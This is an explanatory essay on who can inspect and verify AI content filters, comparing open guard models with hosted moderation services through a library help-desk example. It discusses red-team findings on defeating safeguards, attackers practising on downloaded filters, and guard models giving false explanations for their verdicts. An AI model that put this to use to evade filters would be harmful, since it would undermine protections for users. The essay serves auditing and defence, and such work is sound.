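# Who can check an AI safety mechanism: community inspection, provider control and auditability

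## What there is to check in a safety mechanism, and who can check it

A safety mechanism is any part of an AI service that exists to prevent or detect harm. The most familiar kind is the content filter, software that reads the messages going into and out of an AI model and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Other kinds include monitors, which watch what an AI system does and raise an alarm, and access rules, which determine who may use which functions. The provider is the organisation that supplies the AI model or the mechanism. The deploying community consists of the organisations that put the system to use and the people who use it or are affected by it there.

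Communities that deploy an AI system rely on the provider's claims about its safety mechanisms. How far they can check those claims depends on who controls access to the mechanisms. A mechanism is community-inspectable if the deploying community can examine and test it without asking the provider's permission each time. It is provider-controlled if only the provider examines it, or if others examine it on the provider's terms. "Community-inspectable" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term; most writers on the subject refer to openness, access and auditing. A verification system consists of the tools, records and people involved in checking a claim.

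### A filter in a library

Suppose a network of public libraries runs an AI help desk. A language model answers readers' questions about opening hours, overdue loans or what to read on a subject, and a safety filter checks every question and answer. The libraries rent both the model and the filter from a provider. When the filter stops a message, the reader sees only a short apology. A pupil asks for books on a massacre that took place in the region a century ago and gets this apology.

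In March 2025 the library-software company Ex Libris, part of Clarivate, released an AI research assistant for its Summon catalogue search. Within a week librarians reported that searches for "Tulsa race massacre", the 1921 attack on a Black district in Oklahoma, ended in an error message. Singley (2025), in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, describes systematically trying other terms from a school library in North Carolina and getting errors for the Rwandan and Armenian genocides, for lynching and for "covid data". Ex Libris replied that its AI service provider's safeguard policies, which its own applications did not control, caused the errors, and it suggested different phrasing. Librarians wanted to know who the provider was, what its policies were, which terms it blocked and whether libraries could have local control. According to Singley, they got no comprehensive answer.

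### Five questions about one filter

Those librarians were asking for several different things at once, and it helps to pull them apart. The libraries with the help desk might ask:

1. What rule should the filter enforce?
2. Does the software carry out that rule?
3. Is that software the software that actually runs?
4. How well does it work on the libraries' own readers?
5. Who must act if it fails?

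The rule is a written text, and it has to be specific for anyone to check the filter against it. A provider might publish a policy that the filter blocks instructions for violence but allows historical discussion. If the provider publishes only a general statement about responsible AI, nobody can tell whether the filter blocked the pupil's question by mistake or because the rule required it.

To check whether the software carries out the rule, someone has to examine its code and settings. If the filter is itself a trained AI model (a guard model), they also have to examine millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The policy may exempt history, but the filter may still block the word "massacre" because somebody set the threshold for violence too low. There may also be more than one piece of software to check. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* (2025) describes one filter belonging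 to the language model's maker and another belonging to the cloud company that hosts it, in addition to the instructions Clarivate writes to steer the model. A reader who gets an error message cannot tell which layer produced it.

Even a perfect reading of the code shows only what that code does. The provider's servers may be running last month's version, or the same version with different settings. This can happen without bad faith, for example when an update goes out late. Confirming what the servers run requires evidence about the machines themselves, such as signed statements from their hardware and public logs of software versions.

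A filter can fail by letting harmful messages through or by blocking harmless ones. An error rate averaged over all the provider's customers may hide what happens in a library. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1 harmless message in 100. At a library help desk that receives 10,000 harmless messages a month, it then blocks 100 of them. Few readers will notice a pattern if those 100 are spread at random. But if they are all questions about wars and persecutions, and the desk receives 200 such questions a month, the filter blocks half of them while the provider's figure of 1 in 100 remains correct.

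The duty to act depends more on contracts and law than on software. The contract may require the provider to keep the filter switched on but not mention harmless messages that the filter blocks. The library can then pass the pupil's complaint to the provider, but the provider has no contractual duty to act on it.

A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates similar questions for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as databases and e-mail. For a single past action, an auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the record is trustworthy. Any of these can fail while the other four appear to hold, though the rest are of little use without a trustworthy record. The paper also shows that if the record lacks a field the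 policy depends on, compliance is "undecidable", however many events the record contains. The libraries would have this problem if their log recorded each stopped message but not the category that triggered the stop, because nobody could then tell from the log whether the filter had followed its policy.

### Open on one question, closed on another

Most frameworks for AI openness treat "open" and "closed" as the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with systems that people can reach only over the internet and systems they can download in between. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists four degrees. For the most open systems, developers release everything others need to reproduce them, including training data. The second degree covers systems that meet the Open Source Initiative's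 definition, which requires detailed information about the data but not always the data itself. The third covers models with public weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) but no public data, and the fourth covers systems with only some parts public. Each degree includes all the requirements of the less open ones.

A single line of this kind is too simple for a safety mechanism, because an arrangement can rank high on one of the five questions and low on another. Three arrangements that the libraries might meet show this.

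| Arrangement | Rule | Code | What runs | Performance on readers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes its policy and keeps the filter secret | Open | Closed | Closed | Partly open, if the libraries may send test messages | Depends on the contract |
| The provider publishes policy and filter, and runs the filter itself | Open | Open | Closed, unless the provider supplies proof | Open to testing | Depends on the contract |
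| The libraries download the published filter and run it themselves | Open | Open | Open to the libraries' IT staff, closed to readers | Open to testing | Largely the libraries |

In the middle row, the filter's code, weights and training data could all be public, giving it the top rating on any scale of openness, and the libraries still would not know whether the published filter was the one processing their messages.

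### Terms for checking

Five words recur in this field, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines transparency as making information about a developer's operations or AI systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. Inspectability means being able to examine and test the mechanism itself. A provider that posts its filter policy online but forbids its library customers to probe the filter gives them transparency about the rule but no inspectability.

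Verifiability is a property of claims, and Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement on which evidence and arguments can bear. "Our filter is responsible" does not meet this definition, because the libraries could send the filter test messages for a year without refuting the claim. "Our filter stops fewer than 1 in 100 harmless messages" does, provided somebody has defined "harmless". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures what a system or an organisation is like. Checking whether the published filter is the one that runs is verification, while measuring how it treats the libraries' readers is evaluation, at least until the provider commits to a figure.

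Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can obtain enough evidence to confirm or refute a claim. A precise claim can still be hard to audit. If a provider promises to delete readers' messages after thirty days, the promise is clearly true or false, but outsiders cannot see the servers that hold the evidence. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes the same gap in law, where a provider's own documents and statements may satisfy a statute even though no independent party can check the claims in them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from transparency because good records and logs can make a system fit for independent assessment whether or not it is transparent. For example, a provider could show everything to one auditor bound to secrecy and publish nothing.

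Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Nian and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, and they argue that this is impossible without auditability. Accountability in the broader sense requires more than auditability, because someone must also be able to impose consequences. Suppose that the libraries test the filter thoroughly and show that it blocks half of all questions about persecution, and that the provider accepts their results. If no contract, regulator or rival supplier gives the provider a reason to repair the filter, the pupil will still get an apology instead of an answer.

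How much anyone can inspect depends on their access, and the standard terms for access come from software testing. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the values it computes while processing a message). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds the term outside-the-box access for access to information around a model, such as training records, documents and code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

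Casper and colleagues point out that a tester with black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the system around it. Singley had this problem when searching for the documentary *No Other Land* and its Palestinian and Israeli directors. Some queries produced errors, and others returned thin or inaccurate results. Singley could not tell from the search box whether a filter was suppressing the subject or the catalogue held little about it.

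### Who belongs to the deploying community

In the library network, "the community" includes at least three parties who do not all see the same things: the IT staff, the readers, and any outside researchers who act on the readers' behalf.

The IT staff hold the contract, the settings page and whatever logs the provider passes on. They may know a great deal about networks but little about machine learning, and they want a working service and a responsive supplier. Readers see only an apologetic error message, but they alone know what they were asking and why. They are also unlikely to report the problem. Singley was nearly certain that a student who saw the error message would change topic and tell nobody. Readers' wishes also conflict, since a parent may want a stricter filter than a local historian does. Outside researchers have skill and time, but they have no automatic right to see readers'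 messages, which libraries have good reason to keep private. Researchers whom the provider has not hired are what Cen and Alur call third-party auditors, a group that also includes journalists and non-profits.

Publishing a mechanism does not make all these people equally able to check it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility, since a system may be fully public and still out of reach for many of the groups it affects. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) gives the invented example of an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with a licence that lets anyone adapt it. The speakers may not know what "open source" means, and would then probably never learn that they can download the model and change it. Even people who know the term understand it differently; interviews in *AI Systems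 as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found meanings that ranged from "free of charge" to full sight of how the makers built the system. So the IT staff may be the only people who can in practice inspect a filter, unless the readers can find someone competent to inspect it for them.

Members of the community may also need to check one another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the roles of model developer, deployer and end user, any of whom may misbehave. For example, a deployer can lie about which model it is serving, and a user can write messages designed to get past the safeguards. The libraries' readers may therefore want evidence about the libraries as well as the provider, and the libraries have some reason to be wary of a few of their readers.

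### Inspecting and changing

The right to inspect a mechanism is separate from the right to change it. Open-source licences tend to blur this distinction because they grant both rights together. The Open Source Initiative's definition, as Paris and Rismani summarise it, covers using, studying, modifying and sharing a system. One reason to keep the two rights separate for a safety filter is that a user has a fair claim to know what it blocks, but a much weaker claim to turn it off for everyone else, including children.

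The IT staff might also be able to change the filter without being able to inspect it, for example if a provider gives the libraries a control marked "low", "medium" and "high" without explaining what any setting does. And a right to change something is of little use without the means. Paris and Rismani mention models whose licence permits modification but whose retraining takes more computing power than most people can get. A small library network with a downloaded guard model could be in that position.

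In the Ex Libris case, librarians found the fault by entering a list of terms in a search box, but as far as Singley's account goes, none of them had a setting they could change. *When AI Shadowbans Research* (McKissock, 2025), a post for the library of the Illinois Institute of Technology, traces the errors to what was apparently the content filter of Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service behind the assistant. By September 2025, months after the librarians found the fault, Clarivate had adjusted its filter settings. It reported that searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for instructions on building weapons did not.

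## Publishing the mechanism: code, model weights and written rules

The librarians who tested the Ex Libris assistant could reach its filter only through a search box, because the filter ran on a vendor's computers. With a hosted moderation service, the customer usually sends in a text and gets back a verdict or a set of scores, and the vendor keeps the model. Since 2023, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others have also released guard models that anyone can download. A library network that runs one of these can read its instructions, test it as often as it likes and, in some cases, rewrite the rule it applies.

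### One question, three filters

In the earlier example of the pupil's question about the massacre, the libraries might be choosing between Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's hosted moderation service.

Llama Guard is a language model that classifies messages by responding to a prompt. The library's software assembles the prompt from an instruction to look for unsafe content, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the answer format. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the whole template for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and its fourteen default categories, S1 to S14. The model's answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" answer includes a second line with the category codes. The category closest to the pupil's question is S1, violent crimes, which covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" such crimes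 and lists genocide as an example. A request for history books does none of those things, so the library can check an answer of "unsafe, S1" against the published text and call it an error.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, and *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used the probability of the first token in the answer as the classifier's score. The one-word answer "unsafe" might therefore have a score of 99% or 55%, and a library that finds the filter too strict could block only when the score is above 80%. But a score of 80% may not be right eight times in ten, because *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no clear evidence that such probabilities are calibrated in that way.

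The category list is an input too, so the library can shorten it. S6 forbids specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and a public library gets many questions close to that line. Inan and colleagues trained the original model to handle deletions. In some training examples, they removed the category that the message violated and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given. How well later versions follow an edited list is less certain. In its documentation, Meta invites deployers to rewrite the category descriptions, but *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories. A library that deletes S6 would have to test whether the model still applies it.

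gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, has no default list, so the library writes its own policy and submits it with every message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, produced with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria and short examples close to the boundary. It recommends a length of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page. The library could define a "benign mention" as a sensitive subject that comes up in study, news or fiction, and include the pupil's question as an example of an allowed message. The model generates reasoning about the policy and then a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as 0 or 1 with a rule number. If the library changes a sentence in the policy, the new rule applies from the next message on.

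OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) acknowledges two drawbacks of this flexibility. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and the model needs a lot of time and computing power. The larger of its two sizes fits on one H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Few small libraries own an H100, so most would probably use the smaller size or rent a machine.

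The hosted service is the easiest to use. The library sends the text and receives an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The library cannot rewrite the categories, but it can ignore the flag and set its own cut-offs on the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocks.

That advice matters for the pupil because the service's "violence" category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, and any honest account of a massacre depicts all three. A high score for the help desk's answer would therefore be correct by the service's definition, and the mistake would lie with whoever used the score to block the answer. The same account would pass under Llama Guard's S1, because it does not enable, encourage or excuse the crime.

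The three designs also differ in how the written rule affects the verdict. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier, such as those in its hosted service, is never given the policy. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels. The published description therefore shows what the labellers were looking for, which may differ slightly from what the classifier learned. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the text of the policy as input each time it classifies something. Llama Guard takes its category list as input each time too, but its training has already fixed how it interprets the categories.

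### What the providers publish and what they keep

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI's hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public | Withheld |
| Rule | Full text of fourteen default categories | The deployer writes it | Short descriptions of thirteen categories |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld, with a general description |
| Threshold | The deployer can set one on the first token's probability | No numerical threshold; the policy draws the line | OpenAI's own for the flag, undisclosed; the deployer can set others on the scores |
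| Updates | When the deployer installs them | When the deployer installs them | When OpenAI makes them |

Even developers who release their models for download tend to keep the training data closed, and Meta has become less open about its data over time. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues reported that Meta's in-house testers had labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and they published the count for each category, including 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm. They used a quarter of the full set for evaluation. A library that wants a filter to notice readers in distress can see from these counts that the set had few such examples. *TRACE* gives no total for any later version and lists the data for Llama Guard 4 only as "In-house Data". It names the training set and gives its size for two rival models, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard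 (86,759 examples) and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard (514,617).

For the hosted service, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data as a mixture of public internet text, material from partners, users and trainers, and synthetic examples. It also gives one accuracy figure per category, from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with violence at 0.875. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the scores separate harmful from harmless messages across all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. A library cannot use these figures to work out how often the flag is wrong, because the flag depends on a single threshold that OpenAI has not disclosed. The tests also date from September 2024. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on its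 scores may need recalibration, so a cut-off of 0.7 that suits the libraries this year may not suit them next year. A downloaded model stays the same until the library replaces it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, published at the launch of gpt-oss-safeguard, describes that model as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".

Within a week of OpenAI's release, Pistilli and Kaffee observed in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) that the tools were now open but the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems were not. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an approach it uses internally in a tool named Safety Reasoner, which classifies outputs against a detailed taxonomy. It did not release that taxonomy with the model. For its published results on a public set of moderation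 examples from 2022, OpenAI ran the models with its internal policies, so outsiders cannot repeat the test even though they have the model and the messages.

OpenAI has since narrowed the gap a little with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced six policies for young users on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. The policies are ready for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, and the one on dangerous activities explicitly allows news reports that lack replicable detail, an exemption of the kind a library would want to copy. OpenAI adds that the six do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies, so Pistilli and Kaffee's observation still holds for the rest. A library can run its own filter without OpenAI's rules, but it needs those rules, not just the download, to check whether an assistant built on OpenAI's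 service treats its readers as OpenAI intends.

### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

OpenAI says developers can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. A teacher who asks why the filter blocked a pupil's question would prefer a written explanation to a score of 0.83. But the same model produces both the explanation and the verdict, and the explanation may not accurately describe what led to the verdict.

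gpt-oss-safeguard generates its reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, though it may not include everything that did. The user guide also suggests asking for a short "rationale" in the final output, and recommends that the model decide first and justify afterwards, in which case the rationale cannot have contributed to the verdict.

Other guard models have given reasons that were plainly false. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai tested three guard models that explain their judgements, using chatbot answers to questions from asylum seekers. Glider faulted one answer for misrepresenting several names that did not appear in it. FlowJudge marked another as dangerous for discouraging medical help, which the answer had not done. Both models also described laws or contact details as accurate when they had no way to look them up.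 gpt-oss-safeguard was not in the test and may invent fewer reasons, but a fluent explanation from any guard model still needs to be checked against the message.

A library that runs the model itself can also test whether the stated reason explains the verdict. If the stated reason for a block is that the message requested instructions, staff can remove that request and submit the message again. If the verdict stays the same, this suggests that the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. Staff can repeat the test with hundreds of edited messages without paying for each call or sending readers' words to anyone else.

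The reasoning has a more modest use even if it does not accurately describe the computation. If it repeatedly shows a definition being misread, the policy writers can see which sentence to rewrite. ROOST's rules engine, Osprey, can store the reasoning along with the rule that called the model and the policy category the model returned. With such a log, the libraries would at least know which category led to the pupil's question being blocked, even if they doubted the stated reason.

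### What the public benchmarks measure

A library might look up which guard model performs best before testing any itself. The published rankings contradict one another, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in whose definition of "harmful" the researchers used.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested fourteen downloadable models on 79,331 English prompts. It ranked them by recall, the share of harmful messages that a filter flags, and also reported precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest recall, at 84%. Llama Guard 4 reached 33% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 25%. The three authors work at Domyn, and none of the fourteen models is Domyn's.

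Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, two of the best-known guard models, missed most of the prompts the benchmark labelled unsafe, but much of that result reflects a mismatch between the benchmark's rule and the filters' rules. Of the 43,393 prompts labelled unsafe, 31,583 (73%) come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, whose labels derive from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer. A prompt counted as unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven dimensions. Each score was an average of the prompt's score and that of the text that continued it, although the benchmark tests only prompts. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity or harassment, and its recall on those was 12% and 19%. On two small sets of requests designed to draw out harmful answers, 257 prompts in all, it caught 92% and 93%. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83% on those sets, but 20% on RealToxicityPrompts.

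Qwen Guard's lead also depends on how its third label, "controversial", is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 47% and its rank from first to tenth. Even in first place, its recall of 84% and precision of 69% imply that it flagged about 46% of the prompts labelled safe in this mix, which would worry a librarian. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm, but a library may well weigh the two differently.

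Another test reversed the ranking of the two models. *SafePro* (2026) evaluated them on harmful instructions to AI agents that do professional work. gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of the instructions, and a larger version of Qwen Guard detected 10.9%.

Kang and colleagues compared nineteen filters, including hosted ones, across eight domains such as law, finance and education. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and had language models write messages that break each rule, along with harmless messages on the same topics. In education, OpenAI's hosted service caught 3.7% of the violations, Llama Guard 4 caught 23%, and Granite Guardian, a small model from IBM, caught 84%. OpenAI's service caught 47% in cybersecurity. The education rules cover topics such as academic dishonesty and student privacy, which are not among OpenAI's thirteen categories, so the 3.7%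 again reflects the service's scope as much as its accuracy. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, a company that sells guardrails. Its products are not among the nineteen, but it stands to gain if buyers think poorly of existing filters.

NVIDIA had a more direct interest in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA and which includes several NVIDIA models. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. It also discloses the three public datasets, 7,232 prompts in total, and the exact instructions it gave each model, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the runs on the downloadable models. One of the datasets, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that use words common in harmful ones, which is close to the pupil's problem.

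All these averages leave out language almost entirely. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes how Mozilla.ai began its work on language by testing chatbots. Native speakers scored chatbot answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the recurring failures became the basis for written policies. One danger was advice to contact the home country's embassy, which looks harmless under a general policy but may expose a political refugee to arrest. A smaller test of the guard models used 30 scenarios, each in English and Farsi. Three chatbots each answered all 60 versions, and each guard model judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under its Farsi translation.

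Since the two policies mean the same, the judgements should agree. Glider's score changed by two points or more on a five-point scale in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5 nano, a general model that Mozilla.ai used as a judge, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's judgements changed in at most 3%, but it was lenient throughout, so its stability may not mean much. The evidence is limited in places, because one bilingual author supplied all the human scores, and Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so chance may explain some of the changes. Even so, a library with Farsi-speaking readers has enough reason to distrust an English average. The same question remains open for gpt-oss-safeguard, since OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) evaluates several languages in chat but not in classification under a policy.

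### A test with the library's own messages

The library can instead measure the filter on its own messages, under its own rule. Suppose the staff collect 1,000 help desk messages and remove the readers' names. Two librarians label each message separately and then settle their disagreements, which gives 50 harmful messages and 950 harmless ones. Then they run the filter on the messages.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
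|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

This table is a confusion matrix, and the basic measures are fractions of its rows and columns:

- Recall is 40 of the 50 harmful messages, or 80%.
- Precision is 40 of the 78 flagged messages, or 51%.
- The false-positive rate is 38 of the 950 harmless messages, or 4%.

The recall figure rests on only 50 messages, and another 50 would have given a somewhat different result. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n messages, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

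(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

With a recall of p = 0.8 on n = 50 harmful messages, the interval is about 67% to 89%. The library can rule out that the filter catches nearly everything, but it cannot tell whether the filter misses one harmful message in three or one in nine. With 200 harmful messages and the same recall, the interval would shrink to about 74% to 85%.

Overall accuracy would be a poor summary here because the filter classified 952 of the 1,000 messages correctly (95.2%), while a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 95.0%. Hu notes in *Safety-Flag* that most evaluations of AI moderators still report overall accuracy.

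Precision is the figure most likely to surprise a library that has read a vendor's brochure, because it depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose the vendor tests the same filter on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages. With 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, it flags 400 of the harmful messages and 20 of the harmless ones, so the vendor can truthfully report a precision of 95%. At the help desk, where one message in twenty is harmful, nearly half of the blocked messages are harmless. If one in two hundred were harmful, about nine in ten blocked messages would be harmless.

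The staff can also read the 38 false alarms. Suppose that 30 of the 950 harmless messages were about wars and persecutions and that the filter flagged 19 of them. That is 63%, against 2% for the other harmless messages. The group is small, but its interval runs from about 46% to 78%, so sampling error does not explain the difference. Staff could also sort the errors by language or by branch. A vendor could not do this for them, because it does not know which groups matter in that town and has no labels made under the library's rule.

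Mozilla.ai's open-source package any-guardrail makes it practical to repeat the exercise with several filters, including all three designs from the pupil's example. It gives different guard models a common interface, so a user can switch models by changing a name in the code, as *Introducing any-guardrail* explains. For OpenAI's hosted service, the package treats a message as unsafe if OpenAI flags it or if any score exceeds the user's threshold, according to its page on *OpenAI Moderation*. Raising the threshold therefore never overrides OpenAI's flag, and a library that wants a more lenient filter has to work with the raw scores. For Llama Guard, the package returns category codes but no score.

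Staff running a local test can't calculate recall if they read only the flagged messages, because they never see the ten harmful ones that got through. Harmful messages may also be rare. If one in 200 is harmful, someone has to read about 10,000 messages to find 50. The library can borrow or invent harmful examples instead, but then the recall applies only to those examples, and the library has to estimate precision using the actual proportion of harmful messages at the desk. If staff rewrite their policy until it handles the 1,000 messages well, they need new messages to test whether it has improved.

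A library could do all this without a published model by sending its 1,000 messages to the hosted service and filling in the same table. It would need permission to share readers' questions with the vendor, and the results may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model. If the library downloads the model instead, it can keep the messages on its own computers, and the results stay valid for that model and policy as long as readers keep asking similar questions.

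### What the published files leave open

A library that downloads Llama Guard 4 receives the model's 12 billion weights. The staff can copy, alter and run the model, but they cannot look up how it will treat the word "massacre". They have to test it by submitting questions about massacres, and any kind of question that nobody thinks to submit goes untested. People who want to get past the filter can run the same tests. The staff can read the category text, but it is an instruction that the model may follow badly.

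The model a provider publishes may not be the one it runs. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard and its internal Safety Reasoner as separate systems, and the internal one did slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts. A fault that librarians find in the downloaded model may or may not exist in the filter behind ChatGPT. Similarly, if a provider says it runs Llama Guard 4 on its own servers, libraries can't check this by testing their own copy, which would give the same answers whatever version or settings the provider used.

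## The case for keeping mechanisms closed, and the replies

The main argument for keeping filters secret is that people who want to get past a published filter can download it and practise, just as library staff can download it and test it. The other arguments are that a provider with many customers can see misuse that no single customer would notice, that it can repair a central mechanism at once, and that the design is a trade secret. Only the arguments about attackers and trade secrets are reasons for secrecy. The other two are reasons for the provider to run the filter itself, which it could do even if it had published the filter.

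### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard reply to the argument about attackers comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now state it, is that a cipher should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

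The principle works because a cipher separates the part that is easy to change from the part that is not. A computer encrypts a message m by applying a procedure E to m and a key k, which gives E(k, m). The procedure may run on millions of devices, and replacing it can take years. The key is a random number. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and practically any of them will do. If an enemy steals the key, the users pick another, and the stolen one cannot decrypt anything they encrypt afterwards. The designers can therefore publish E and invite any cryptographer to attack it.

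A guard model's weights make a poor key, although its formula resembles a cipher's. The model computes a score f(w, x) from its weights w and a message x, and the software blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold t. Developers have to find the weights through training, at some expense, and almost any other set of numbers would give a useless filter. New weights trained on the same examples will probably misjudge many of the same messages. Secrecy also hinders testing more than it does for a cipher. A cryptographer who knows E but not k can still judge the cipher, while a tester who knows f but not w knows almost nothing about the filter, because everything it learned is in the weights. The threshold is easy to change, but it is a single number, and someone who sends enough test messages can often estimate it.

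The 2018 paper *Bridging Machine Learning and Cryptography in Defence Against Adversarial Attacks* cites Kerckhoffs and proposes a classifier with a secret key, so that the rest of the design could be public. Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have no such key.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies only in part to filters. Relying on secrecy is as risky for filters as for ciphers, since weights can leak and people can learn how a filter behaves by using it. But filter designers, unlike cipher designers, cannot count on being able to publish their designs with almost no loss of security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that even in ordinary computer security, hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security and, in the long experience of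 security researchers, leads to weaker designs.

Security researchers also rely on the idea that many reviewers will find the faults in published code. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) examined language models whose developers publish everything, and concluded that this idea holds mainly for the program code around the model. Reviewers can read code, and programmers can often correct it in a few lines, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way to learn how it will behave. The training data is too large to inspect closely, and a few poisoned documents in it can plant a hidden fault. Repairing a model with light retraining takes little compute, but it is unreliable and sometimes only makes the weakness harder to find.

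This suggests treating the parts of a library's filter separately. The case for publishing the code that assembles the prompt, applies the threshold and writes the log is about as strong as it is for any other software. Publishing the weights weakens security and helps defenders less than publishing the code does.

### How much the weights help an attacker

Zingg and colleagues reviewed studies showing that attacks designed with access to a model's weights are highly effective and can outperform the best attacks designed without it. The evidence on filters is thinner. Zingg and colleagues cite "some evidence" that access to a model's guardrails raises attacks' success rate. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. A provider that keeps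 its filter secret is therefore still exposed to what attackers learn from other companies' open-weight models.

Closed systems have held up better in some cases. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute's expert testers took ten minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. They defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards on open-weight systems failed very quickly, but so did those on the less well-defended closed systems, and the Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A closed filter can be much harder to defeat than an open one, but closing a filter seems to add little protection without that effort.

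These figures probably overstate how much publishing a filter would harm a library that uses it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the filter that comes with it, which is a large part of why such systems are hard to defend. A reader at the help desk can't switch off a filter that runs on the library's own server, even with a copy of it at home.

However, someone who downloads a filter can practise attacking it without alerting anyone, and this may be the greater drawback of publishing it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months in which UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. By the end, finding an attack that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

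### What secrecy hides from defenders

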